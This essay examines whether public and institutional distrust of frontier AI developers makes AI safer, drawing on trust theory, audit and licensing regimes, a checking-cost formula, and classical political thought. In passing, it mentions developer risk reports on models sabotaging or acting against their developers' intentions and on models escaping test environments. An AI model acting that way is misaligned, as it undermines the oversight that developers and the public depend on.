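# Whether Distrust of AI Developers Improves Safety

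## What it means to trust or distrust an AI developer

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that build some of the most capable AI models. Many citizens, regulators and researchers distrust them, and people who work on AI governance disagree about whether that distrust makes the technology safer. Distrust can lead to inspections and rules that make a company more careful. It can also cause political deadlock, lead companies to disclose less about their work, or push development to countries with weaker oversight.

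When a developer publishes an estimate of the danger from its own models, readers have to decide how far to trust it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated as "very low, but not fully negligible" the risk that the company's models would act against their developers' intentions in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. In April 2026, after assessing a stronger model called Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic still considered the overall risk very low, though higher than for earlier models. By August, it had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

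Hardly anyone outside Anthropic can rerun the tests behind its estimate that the risk is low, and some of the evidence is not public. A reader who accepts the estimate therefore relies on Anthropic's word, or on the word of someone who has seen more of the evidence.

### Hardin's account of trust

The political theorist Russell Hardin treated trust as a relation with three parts, "A trusts B to do X", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. The question "Do you trust Anthropic?" therefore has no single answer until X is specified. A reader might trust Anthropic to report its test results honestly but not to have designed tests that would detect the danger. Or the reader might trust it on both counts and still doubt that it would hold back a profitable model after a bad result.

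Hardin also gave an account of why A would trust B, which he called encapsulated interest. I trust you when I think you have your own reason to look after my interests, usually because you want our relationship to continue. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), as quoted in the glossary of the research project InterPARES Trust, he wrote that "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". Trust of this kind is a judgement about incentives, and it can be wrong. Hardin added in *Internet Capital* (2004) that the other party may break faith despite having a strong interest in keeping it.

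Hardin drew two limits on encapsulated interest that bear on AI companies. It cannot govern dealings among strangers, because nobody can have vast numbers of the relationships it depends on. It also fails when the stakes are very large, even between people who know each other well. As an example, he asked who would sell a house in return for a legally unenforceable promise of monthly payments over twenty years. A business that pays for access to a model has an ongoing relationship with the developer and can take its money elsewhere, but a person who has never used the model bears a share of any catastrophic risk and has no business to withdraw.

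Hardin pointed to substitutes for trust where it is lacking. One is reputation, which he thought matters because of future business. A shop treats its customers fairly because it wants them to return. His example was John Wanamaker, the Philadelphia shopkeeper who drew crowds by offering a full refund on anything he sold. Hardin thought customers in such dealings hardly need to trust the seller and need only a competent one. The comparison fits a subscriber who wants good answers from a chatbot much better than it fits a citizen worried about catastrophe, because a company cannot undo a catastrophe with a refund.

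The other substitute is certification by a third party that can judge what the buyer cannot. In AI, the third party is an outside assessor, independent of the developer, that examines its models, safety claims or internal practices. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has assessed several of Anthropic's risk statements. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported that conclusion. The review did not show that the risk was high, but it gave readers a reason to stop treating Anthropic's estimate as settled.

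Philosophers have objected that Hardin describes reliability and calls it trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the objection with an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He has an interest in the relationship and serves most of their interests, yet the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason. The example suggests that a developer's motives can matter even to someone who cares only about whether a model causes harm. The employer can disregard the interest he is violating because the women do not know about the violation. Similarly, a developer that wants to keep the public's goodwill has much less reason to attend to dangers the public cannot see than to those it can.

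### Trustworthiness, distrust and the state between

Trust is the attitude of someone who relies on a developer. It can rise or fall without any change in the developer's trustworthiness, meaning whether the developer will do what others count on it to do. A persuasive safety report may raise trust in a developer whose practices have not changed, and a scandal at one company may lower trust in a competitor that had no part in it. Public confidence is therefore a poor measure of safety.

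Distrust is more than having no opinion. Somebody who has never read a risk report neither trusts nor distrusts the company behind it. D'Cruz, in *Trust and Distrust* (2020), a survey of the philosophical literature, calls the two attitudes contraries, meaning that a person can't hold both on a given matter but can hold neither. He neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues as financial planners, for example, because he has no evidence either way. The philosopher Paul Faulkner disagrees when it comes to the trust that forms the background of a relationship. He thinks that losing this trust leaves distrust. D'Cruz replies that lost trust can also give way to agnosticism. Suppose a person with a spotless record turns out to have had no opportunity to behave badly. The record then proves little, but it does not count against the person. A developer whose models have caused no catastrophe may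 be in a similar position if the models were too weak to cause one.

A person can also trust and distrust the same party on different matters. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is appropriate to trust a system on the tasks it was trained for and to distrust it on others. This fits Hardin's three-part form, "A trusts B to do X", because X is different in each case.

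Katherine Hawley argues that distrust requires a commitment. On her view, I distrust people when I believe they have committed themselves to something and I still do not rely on them to do it. I do not rely on my colleagues to buy me champagne next Friday, but it would be insulting to say that I distrust them about it, since they never committed to doing it. Frontier developers have made commitments by publishing safety policies. D'Cruz doubts that Hawley's condition is enough. A financier who bets that borrowers will default expects them to break a commitment, but he stands to gain from it, and we would not ordinarily say that he distrusts them. D'Cruz suggests that distrust may be a defensive stance towards someone who poses a threat. That fits AI, where the people who distrust a developer mostly fear being harmed.

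People may distrust an AI developer's motives or its competence. Some may think a company would hide a bad result to protect its revenue. Paaßen and colleagues give the example of a health insurer that uses a certified scoring system to set premiums. The customer has reason for distrust however well the system performs, because the insurer profits from overestimating the risk. Others may believe that a company is sincere but doubt that it knows how to measure the danger. Anthropic gave grounds for that doubt in April 2026, when it disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors posed significant safety risks for the model in question, but said its standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

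Doubts about a developer's competence and doubts about its honesty need different remedies. Better tests and a second team of experts can address doubts about competence, but they do little about a company that would conceal the results. That problem requires access to the original records and a penalty for lying. In practice, the two doubts tend to merge. D'Cruz describes a man who offers to wire your house but who you suspect doesn't know his limits. You probably won't let him do the plumbing either, because you no longer believe what he says about his abilities. A developer that confidently reports a mistaken judgement about a risk invites the same distrust of its other claims.

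Distrust of an AI developer is well-grounded when it rests on evidence about the developer's incentives, competence or record, and would change if that evidence changed. If someone would reject the developer's risk estimates whether favourable or unfavourable, and whatever the tests had found, their distrust is not well-grounded.

### The public, the regulator and the rule

The claim that distrust improves safety conflates three different things. One is public distrust. Many people expect AI companies to act against their interests, or to lack the skill to control what they build. Opinion polls can measure this attitude, which may rest on close attention to a company's record or on a general dislike of the industry. Holding it does not in itself involve inspecting what a company does.

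A regulator's distrust can be a working assumption. An official who reads that the risk is low may ask for the underlying data and plan for the estimate being wrong, without believing that anyone has lied. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as distrust. Meena Krishnamurthy, drawing on Martin Luther King's writings on white moderates, defines politically valuable distrust as a confident belief that others will not act justly. Erich Matthes objects, in D'Cruz's summary, that distrust can be a decision to withdraw reliance. The regulator's stance fits Matthes' description much better, because an official can adopt it for a new kind of model and drop it when the evidence arrives, which is hard to do with a belief.

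Institutionalised distrust is a rule, or a body that applies one, that subjects everyone in a position of power to routine checks. An inspector examines a passenger lift whether or not anybody suspects the manufacturer. Liberal political thought applied the idea to the state, and the publisher's description of Hardin's edited volume *Distrust* traces the limits on power in the US constitution to the assumption that citizens should not trust government. Routine checks also have a social advantage because they accuse nobody. Calling a person untrustworthy impugns their character, as D'Cruz notes, and people often conceal their distrust to avoid giving offence.

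Public distrust and audit rules can exist without each other. People may distrust AI developers even where no law requires inspection, and an audit rule may operate for years while most voters have never heard of it. Evidence that an audit rule works is therefore not evidence that a more distrustful public would make AI safer.

Scholars dispute how far such rules can replace trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that monitoring and constraint leave less room for trust beyond some threshold, and Hardin argued for government without trust. In *Trust without knowledge*, Möllering (2013) replied that people may overrate trust in government, but that calling it impossible or unnecessary is an overstatement. The outside reviews of Anthropic's risk statements support Möllering to some extent. For its March 2026 review of a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used an unredacted copy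 that Anthropic had shared. METR could therefore check claims that the public could not, but it still had to rely on Anthropic for material, and readers had to rely on METR.

### What oversight can require

Different kinds of oversight require outsiders to place different amounts of trust in a frontier developer. A publication duty requires the developer to publish documents such as its safety policy or its risk assessment for a new model. Critics can examine these documents, but the company still writes them. An incident-reporting duty requires the developer to tell an authority when something goes wrong, for instance when a model escapes its test environment. The authority depends on the company to notice the incident and classify it correctly.

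In an audit, an outside assessor compares what the company says with what it does. The audit's value depends on the assessor's access, skill and independence. Under licensing, the developer may not train or release certain models until a regulator agrees, so a failure to show that a model is safe counts against the company. Under liability, a court makes the developer pay for harm after it happens, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make the developer careful beforehand. That incentive is weaker when victims cannot prove what caused the harm, or when the damage would exceed everything the company owns.

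### From attitude to reduced risk

Safety outcomes improve when actual risk or harm falls. More paperwork, fuller disclosure and greater public confidence may help to bring this about, but they are not safety improvements in themselves. Examples of improvement include fewer serious incidents for a given amount of use, the repair of a flaw that an attacker could have exploited, and a monitoring system that catches misbehaviour it used to miss. Catastrophic risk is harder to assess because nobody can count events that have not happened, so researchers have to rely on indirect signs, such as how often a model behaves dangerously in tests. Any assessment also has to look beyond a single company, because total risk may not fall if stricter oversight sends customers to a less careful competitor.

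Anthropic raised its published risk estimate from "very low" to "low", but this does not mean that its models became more dangerous that month. Anthropic attributed the change to its own uncertainty, and the higher estimate may even reflect better knowledge. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) also reported that the company did not plan to release an internal model, "Model 2", which appeared more powerful than its best public one. Holding a model back is a change in conduct, and it prevents outsiders from using the model. How much it lowers total risk depends on what the company does with the model internally, and Anthropic was not slowing its development overall.

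Public distrust makes AI safer only if it leads journalists, regulators or outside assessors to scrutinise the developer, the scrutiny changes what the developer does, and the change reduces risk. If each of these three steps happened half the time, independently of the others, distrust would reduce risk in one case out of eight. The real proportions are unknown, and a step can also backfire, as when a company responds to scrutiny by keeping fewer written records. Institutionalised distrust does not need the first step, because rules require scrutiny whatever the public feels.

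Most of the available evidence covers only the link between people's attitudes and their scrutiny of an institution. *In Government We Distrust*, an analysis of the 2014 General Social Survey in the United States, compares people's trust in government with their commitment to being vigilant watchdogs over it. Higher trust did not always go with the qualities of a good democratic citizen. This is only partial evidence about scrutiny, because a person can believe in vigilance without practising it. The study also concerns government, and voters have ways of watching a legislature that they don't have for a private laboratory.

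Anthropic gave METR a revised version of its Opus 4.6 report on March 3, 2026, and METR expected the public version to change accordingly. METR (2026) described a similar sequence for the report on automated research, with an original review, an updated one and an expected change to the public text. In both cases, the changes were to a document. Showing that the models became safer would require evidence that Anthropic also trained, tested or guarded them differently as a result, and that doing so lowered the risk.

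## When distrust of a frontier developer is justified

Outsiders can study a developer's incentives even when they can't see its test results. They can find out who pays the company, who competes with it and who would suffer if one of its models caused a disaster. Following Hardin's account of trust as encapsulated interest, they can then ask what the developer would lose by neglecting each of these groups. If it would lose little, people have a reason to distrust it even if they know nothing about its managers' honesty.

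### Customers, bystanders and competitors

Paying customers have the most influence over a developer because they can leave, but only on matters they can observe. If a coding model gets worse, a software firm's programmers notice within days and the firm can switch to another company's model. The firm has less influence over how the developer stores the firm's confidential files, because the model's answers wouldn't reveal carelessness and the firm might find out only after a leak.

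People who are not customers have even less influence over a developer than customers do. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality, and a developer takes it into account only if a court, a regulator, public opinion or its own conscience makes it do so. Customers' interests can also conflict with everyone else's. A customer may want a model that refuses fewer requests and is released a month sooner. The customer gets the benefit of both but shares the added danger with the rest of the world. A developer can therefore serve its customers faithfully and still give the public good reason to distrust it.

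Reputation protects the public only against conduct that people eventually discover. Customers see almost nothing, for example, of how a developer secures its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Protecting them costs money and can slow down research, but buyers who cannot tell a well-protected model from a badly protected one will not pay extra for the protection, so heavy spending on it gains the developer no sales. A theft might later expose the neglect, but the developer's reputation would suffer only after others had been harmed.

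Competition also gives developers a reason to hurry. Two developers may each have a new model ready and believe that another month of safety testing would be worthwhile. If only one waits, it loses a month of sales and perhaps some customers for good. Both may therefore release immediately, although each would have preferred that both wait. This can happen even if both are honest and care about safety.

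A company may believe that the first firm to build a far more capable system will stay ahead permanently. If so, it has less reason to worry about what customers will think of it in five years. Outsiders can rarely tell whether managers reason this way, but the possibility makes reputation a less dependable safeguard in AI than in retail.

### Why a developer might be careful anyway

A global catastrophe would harm an AI developer's executives, staff, and their families, whereas a factory's owners can live upstream of its waste. This gives people at the developer a reason to be careful. That reason is strongest for the worst outcomes, which would spare nobody, and weaker for an attack that killed thousands of people in a distant city.

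Developers' personal exposure to the dangers of their systems also does not correct honest mistakes. Pilots share their passengers' risk, yet aviation authorities still test pilots and inspect aircraft. Personal exposure does not remove competitive pressure either. An executive who thinks rivals will build a dangerous system anyway may conclude that if the company stopped, it would lose its position and the danger would be almost unchanged.

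Employees' convictions are another check on developers. Some people work at frontier developers because they worry about what AI could do, and a company that needs scarce researchers has to take their objections seriously. This gives the public indirect influence over the developer, because the developer wants to keep staff who care about the public. That influence fails if managers withhold the relevant facts from those staff or do not mind if they leave. It may also weaken if employees own shares that gain value when the company grows quickly.

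Some developers have adopted legal forms that are supposed to protect the public interest. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's business became one in 2025. Under Delaware law, which governs both, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and a public benefit named in its charter. A board can therefore give up profit for safety with less fear of a lawsuit from investors. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing, so the legal form gives directors little new reason to protect the public if they don't already want to.

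A nonprofit board's formal authority over a developer may have little effect when staff and investors side with management. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that then controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The episode also shows that employees do not always use their influence to support outside control. The board had not accused Altman of a particular safety failure, so the episode does not directly test whether such a board can stop a dangerous project.

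### Trust between unequal parties

Members of the public depend on frontier developers far more than any developer depends on one of them. Farrell (2004) argues in *Trust, Distrust, and Power* that power can affect trust but is distinct from it. In an example he takes from Hardin, if I hold a gun to your head, I know that you have an overwhelming interest in doing what I say, so trust is irrelevant. Similarly, a government that could inspect everything a developer did and halt any release would have little need to trust the company. An ordinary citizen has no such power and has to rely on the developer's reasons for behaving well.

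Reasons to trust a developer may be weak where power is very unequal. In *How Power Affects Our Faith in Others*, Reimann and Schilke (2015) explain that rational actor theories predict people will behave in a trustworthy way when it helps them keep a relationship. On this view, powerful people value each relationship less because they have many possible partners, and the weaker party should foresee this and trust them less. A developer with millions of subscribers fits this description, since losing any one of them hardly affects it.

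*Power Decreases Trust in Social Exchange* (Schilke, Reimann and Cook, 2017) reports that, across several kinds of experimental task, participants with more power trusted their partners less than participants with less power did. In one task, participants could keep a sum of money or send it to a partner. The experimenters tripled whatever a participant sent, and the partner then decided whether to return any of it. Participants who could switch partners sent significantly less than those who could not. In another task, participants imagined being a typist who could offer a new client a free sample in the hope of later work. Those who needed the client more were more willing to offer it. The last of the four studies found that people in a weak position trusted more because they hoped their partner would prove benevolent. Reimann and Schilke think this spares them the anxiety of feeling dependent.

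The result may not hold for public opinion about AI. The experiments involved small exchanges between individuals, and Reimann and Schilke note that only 24% of Americans said in 2014 that they trusted the federal government, despite its far greater power. They suggest that people may trust the powerful less when they don't deal with them personally. If so, the experiments apply best to those who work closely with a developer and need something from it, such as a business built on one company's model or an outside assessor who needs the company's permission to see its records. They should ask whether they trust the developer because of what they have seen or because distrust would be awkward.

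Giving the weaker side more power may work better than trying to make the two sides trust each other. In Hardin's edited volume *Distrust*, Margaret Levi, Matthew Moe and Theresa Buckley studied the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees relations between unions and employers in the US. The board had been unable to overcome the distrust between them, so it tried to equalise their bargaining power. The people who bear the risks of AI could likewise gain from a right to sue or a regulator with real authority, even if they never came to trust the companies.

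### When mistaken trust costs more than mistaken distrust

In "Liberal distrust" (2002), Hardin argued that misplaced trust in a government can do far more harm than needless distrust. A government that abuses its power can ruin or kill its citizens, while unnecessary limits on an honest government make it slower and more irritating. He thought the reverse often holds between individuals. Someone who refuses to deal with honest strangers loses many chances to gain from cooperation, while someone who trusts the wrong stranger over a small matter loses little and learns from it.

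The argument about individuals depends on people being able to start small. The introduction to *Whom Can We Trust?* (2009), a volume edited by Karen Cook, Margaret Levi and Russell Hardin, credits reliable state institutions with letting people begin a relationship at low risk while they learn about each other, and with providing insurance if trust fails. A chatbot subscriber is in roughly this position. He can ask it about something he already knows, check the answer and rely on it more if it does well. He misses out on a useful tool if he is too suspicious and may have to redo an afternoon's work if he is too trusting.

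A developer looks much more like a government when the risk is catastrophic. People can't opt out of the risk by cancelling a subscription, the company knows far more than the people it exposes, and a large enough mistake would be permanent. They also can't test the company's assurances on a small catastrophe first. But a developer has no army or police, and a government that does can overrule it. Misplaced trust in a developer is therefore less dangerous, provided the government finds out in time and is willing to act.

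Needless distrust may also do more harm in AI than in Hardin's case. Citizens can distrust their government and still use its roads and courts, but if a regulator wrongly blocks a safe model, people lose its benefits, which might include help with medical research. Hardin's asymmetry therefore supports asking a developer to show its evidence better than it supports a long ban. Asking does little harm if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, whereas a long ban could do a great deal.

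*Whom Can We Trust?* makes a similar distinction for governments. Healthy scepticism keeps officials responsive, but only if institutions are transparent enough for citizens to watch them. Widespread, deep distrust can undermine those institutions and lead people to stop cooperating. The transparency condition is a problem for AI, because citizens can usually see little of what developers do.

### When checking is worth the cost

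A simple calculation makes the asymmetry more precise. Let *p* be the probability that a developer's safety claim is false, *L* the loss if it is false and nobody checks, *s* the share of that loss that a check would avert, and *C* the cost of the check, including any delay. Checking pays when

*p* × *L* × *s* > *C*.

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot give significant help to someone attacking a power grid. In this invented example, there is a 5% chance that the claim is false, and the expected damage if it is false is $10 billion. A check would avert only 40% of that damage, because assessors would miss some problems and the developer could not fix everything they found. The check would cost $20 million, and the delay to the release would cost another $100 million. The expected benefit is $200 million and the total cost is $120 million, so the check is worthwhile even though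 the claim is 95% likely to be true. If the other figures stayed the same, the check would stop being worthwhile only if the chance of a false claim fell below 3%.

| Case | *p* | *L* | *s* | Expected benefit | Cost | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public's point of view | 5% | $10 billion | 40% | $200 million | $120 million | Yes |
| Assessors have poor access | 5% | $10 billion | 20% | $100 million | $120 million | No |
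| Developer counts a tenth of the loss | 5% | $1 billion | 40% | $20 million | $120 million | No |
| Unlikely but far worse disaster | 0.1% | $1 trillion | 40% | $400 million | $120 million | Yes |

With poor access, the check averts only half as much of the loss and is no longer worth its price. Even reasonable distrust can therefore waste money if it leads only to a superficial audit. In the third row, which again concerns bystanders, the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage but the whole cost of the check, so it would decide against it. It could agree with the public about every probability and still choose badly for the public. People therefore have grounds not to leave the decision to the developer, even if they think it is honest and competent.

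The last row shows why people who worry about catastrophe want checks on claims they think are almost certainly true. The same argument can be abused, because a large enough *L* makes almost any precaution seem worthwhile, however unlikely the disaster. The main protection against this is to be strict about *s*, the share of the loss averted. If nobody can explain how a proposed check would find the problem and what the developer would then do about it, *s* may be close to zero, in which case a large *L* does not justify the check.

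The formula leaves out false alarms. Suppose the check fails 10% of true claims, and each false alarm costs $300 million in further delay. Since 95% of such claims are true, this adds an expected $28.5 million to the cost in the first row. Checking is still worthwhile, but by a smaller margin, and a less accurate test could reverse that conclusion.

### What the record shows

The value of *p* for a particular developer depends partly on whether it has kept its word before. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these commitments into 30 indicators and gave a company a point for each one if its own published documents were sufficient evidence that it had met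 it. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The average was 54% according to the paper's abstract and 53.3% according to its results section. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The results section gives 22.9%, but 17% matches the individual companies' scores.) Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for detecting threats from insiders.

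Some of the pattern fits the companies' incentives. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since buyers want to know. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, and only they had tested their models for every kind of risk named in the commitments. Despite its high score, OpenAI earned no point for reporting its model's limitations.

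The scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish any of this. A company may guard its weights well and say little about it, partly because details could help a thief. The eleven zeros mean that the public could not tell from those companies' own documents whether they had kept their promise on security. They are not evidence that the companies neglected it.

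The scoring could also be generous. The highest average, 92%, was for marking or tracing AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies made no models that produced either, and many of them got the points automatically. Meta received the point for protecting children because it partners with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also can't establish whether the commitments changed what a company did. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to answer that question.

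The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies building the most capable models, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Part of the gap may come from commitments that didn't fit some companies, such as securing model weights for firms that mostly do not develop models. Even so, distrusting all AI companies equally ignores differences visible in their own documents. The evidence stops at the end of 2024, before Anthropic published the risk reports that METR later reviewed, so the ranking may have changed.

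Critics of the industry also draw on the record of older technology companies. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research centre that wants stricter AI laws, considers public distrust appropriate because people have learned from a decade of crises caused by technology. She thinks the evidence shows that self-regulation does not work. This argument partly judges AI developers by what other companies did, since a company such as Anthropic did not exist when social media companies made their best-known mistakes. The inference is still reasonable if AI developers share the incentives that caused those mistakes, such as pressure to grow before anyone understands the harm, but it is weaker if it rests only on their all being technology companies.

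West also noticed that OpenAI tends to call for regulation of future or especially powerful systems, which leaves out what it already sells. Similarly, the White House commitments that the first seven companies signed in July 2023 covered models more powerful overall than any then released. One innocent explanation is that more capable models may well be more dangerous. But a company that supports only rules that don't affect its current products has given little evidence of restraint.

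Employees who resign can offer evidence that published documents leave out. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter. The newsletter also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged the current models to be low-risk. Hubinger was speaking for himself. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

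Someone who leaves a senior job at such a company usually gives up a lot of money, which is a reason to believe that the warning is sincere, but a weaker reason to believe that it is correct. Robinson's criticism is more credible because he knew from his former role how OpenAI produced the documents that outsiders rely on. But outsiders cannot test a verdict as general as "broken", or OpenAI's equally general assurance that it slows down when needed. Both claims would be more convincing with specific examples, such as a release that went ahead over a documented objection, or one that the company delayed because of a test result. Two departures are also weak evidence of what the thousands who stayed think. Some of them may share the worry and believe they can do more from inside.

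### Well-placed trust and democratic distrust

In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later work, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should try to place trust in those who deserve it and withhold it from those who do not. She rejects more or less trust overall as a goal for society. To judge who deserves trust, people need evidence of honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand. On this view, campaigns to raise or lower confidence in AI companies have the wrong goal, because they could succeed by persuading people of something false.

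In the same lectures, however, O'Neill complained that targets and audits often distract professionals from their real work and reward whatever is easiest to measure. A developer could make the same complaint about a safety rule that produced long documents without improving its tests.

Her advice is also hard to follow when the developer controls the evidence. If people should distrust a company only once they have evidence against it, a company can avoid distrust by revealing little. One answer is that people do not need proof of bad intent to refuse to rely on a claim. A bank turns down a borrower who will not show his accounts, even if it has not concluded that he is a fraud. Similarly, it is fair to expect a developer to justify a risk it wants the public to accept.

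In "(White) Tyranny and the Democratic Value of Distrust" (2015), Krishnamurthy argues that distrust can serve democracy by helping people resist tyranny. She builds her account on Martin Luther King's view of white moderates, who said they shared his goals but kept advising him to wait. Because King distrusted them, he put his efforts into direct action, which did not depend on their goodwill.

People who fear powerful AI can see a likeness between the professed sympathizers Martin Luther King Jr. criticized and AI executives who say they share the public's concerns but keep building. Sympathy from those in charge is a poor substitute for a limit on what they can do. But the comparison is limited, because King had long experience of broken promises and the injustice he opposed was in plain view. The most serious charge against AI developers is about a catastrophe that has not happened, and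 the evidence on whether they would act justly as it approached is thin and mixed.

### Telling well-grounded distrust from cynicism

Being able to say in advance what would change one's mind is a better sign of well-grounded distrust than the conclusion one reaches, because cynics can also be right about a particular company. A cynic could read Anthropic's decision to raise its risk estimate in 2026 as an admission of danger, and could have read an unchanged estimate as a cover-up. Someone with well-grounded distrust might say beforehand that they would believe the estimate if independent researchers repeated the main tests and got similar results.

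Well-grounded distrust is also specific. One example is the claim that a developer will underinvest in weight security because customers cannot see it and rivals do not pay for it. An inspector could examine the developer's security to test that claim. "They only care about money" is too general to test this way, because it could be said of any company and any decision.

People who distrust developers should judge each company separately but apply one standard to everyone. A critic who dismisses a developer's unsupported assurance should not accept a former employee's unsupported accusation. Outside assessors and campaigners also have interests, including a need for funding and attention, and their claims deserve the same questions about evidence. A regulator might test its own fairness by asking whether it would have accepted the same safety report from a different company.

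People don't have to trust a developer more merely because time has passed without a disaster. Suppose someone asks a developer for the records behind a safety claim, explains what evidence they would consider adequate, and receives a summary that omits it. If they still distrust the claim a year later, their distrust is justified, not cynical, because the developer has given them nothing that should have changed their mind.

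## How distrust is built into institutions

A citizen who distrusts a developer's safety claim can ask for the records behind it, but the developer can refuse. A law can compel every developer to produce such records, including developers nobody suspects. Long before AI existed, political writers worked out how to design such rules to limit what kings, ministers and parliaments could do. David Hume, James Madison and Jeremy Bentham each relied on a different human motive, and recent AI laws contain elements of all three approaches.

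### Hume's knaves

In his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume repeated political writers' maxim that, in designing a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" with no aim but his private interest. The designer then arranges powers and rewards so that even selfish officials serve the public. Hume called the maxim "false in fact" because he did not believe that everyone was a knave, and he thought it strange that it could still be sound in politics. Hardin, who held that misplaced trust in a government does more harm than needless distrust, read the maxim as caution about risk rather than misanthropy.

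Hume's explanation was that people behave worse in groups. Concern for honour restrains a person acting alone, but a party member can count on the party's approval for anything that serves it, and soon learns to ignore its opponents. If most members of an assembly follow their own interest, the whole assembly acts as though it had no honest members. The same thing could happen at an AI company that employed only honest people. A researcher who would never falsify a result might not challenge a colleague's doubtful one just before a launch that the whole team wants. A rule in Hume's spirit might require someone with nothing to gain from the launch to check the result, whatever the researcher's character.

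A designer who follows the maxim must set one interest against another, but a suitable interest may be hard to find. Hume found the House of Commons a difficult case because it controlled the money the Crown needed to govern, and so could have stripped the Crown of its powers one by one. He thought the Commons held back because many members hoped for offices that the Crown could give them. Critics called this corruption, but Hume thought some of it was necessary to keep the constitution in balance. He admitted that nobody could say how much, since the same powers might be too great under one king and too small under another.

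Job offers can also upset a balance of power. A frontier developer can pay an inspector far more than the government does, so an inspector who hopes for a job there has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. In Hume's Parliament, the prospect of a job restrained the stronger body, but here it would make inspectors more lenient toward the companies they are supposed to restrain.

### Madison's rival branches

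In February 1788, a New York newspaper printed *The Federalist 51*, a defence of the proposed US constitution. Historians usually credit the essay to James Madison, although Alexander Hamilton also claimed it. The essay assumes that officials care about their own power, and argues that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition" by giving each branch of government the means and the motive to resist the others. A president who vetoes a bill because it would weaken the presidency also protects citizens from an overreaching legislature, whether or not he intends to.

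This works only if each branch can act independently. Madison therefore wanted the members of one branch to have as little say as possible in appointing or paying the members of another. If judges depended on the legislature for their pay, he argued, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". He was more flexible about how judges are appointed, because the first concern should be to choose people with the special skill the job requires, and because permanent tenure soon ends any sense of dependence on whoever chose them.

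Madison also saw a weakness in the device, because the branches cannot all be equally strong and the legislature predominates in a republic. He proposed splitting the legislature into two houses elected in different ways and strengthening the executive. He doubted that an absolute veto would be enough, because the executive might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. A regulator with the sole power to block an AI model would raise the same doubts, since it might never dare to stop a popular product, and a government might use the power to punish a company it disliked.

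Madison counted two levels of government as a further security, since the states and the federal government would control each other. American AI law works a little like this, because a developer that escapes a duty in one state may face it in another. Illinois, however, removed local governments as a layer of control. Its new AI law overrides local rules and reserves AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

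In a dissertation on the *Federalist* essays, Ahrens argues that in today's two-party system, distrust between institutions can become distrust between citizens, who are content only while their own party has more control of government. If voters came to see an AI regulator as belonging to one party, the other party's supporters could stop trusting it, however carefully it worked.

### Bentham's publicity

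Bentham, an English philosopher and legal reformer, relied on officials' concern for their reputations. In *Political Tactics*, written around the time of the French Revolution, he argued that an assembly should publish its proceedings so that the public could judge its members. He replied to the objection that this was a system of distrust by saying that every good political institution rests on distrust. He also expected publicity to earn confidence, because people tend to suspect whatever happens in secret. Bruno, in *Vigilance and Confidence* (2017), reads him as holding that trust and distrust go together.

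Publicity works only if somebody pays attention. Bentham divided the public into a large group with no time for politics, another that adopts the opinions of others, and a small one that judges for itself. A developer's safety framework, which explains how the developer will identify and limit severe risks, reaches people in much the same way. Most people will hear about it from a journalist or not at all, and the journalist may rely on a few researchers who can tell whether the tests it describes would find the danger. If those researchers all worked for developers, publishing the framework would do little.

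Bentham accepted secrecy where publication would help an enemy. The same exception is reasonable for details of how a company guards its model weights, but a company could also use it to hide a failure that is merely embarrassing. Someone who can see the withheld information has to judge whether the reason for withholding it is genuine, which is one argument for combining publication with outside audits.

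### Distrust in the rules, trust in daily dealings

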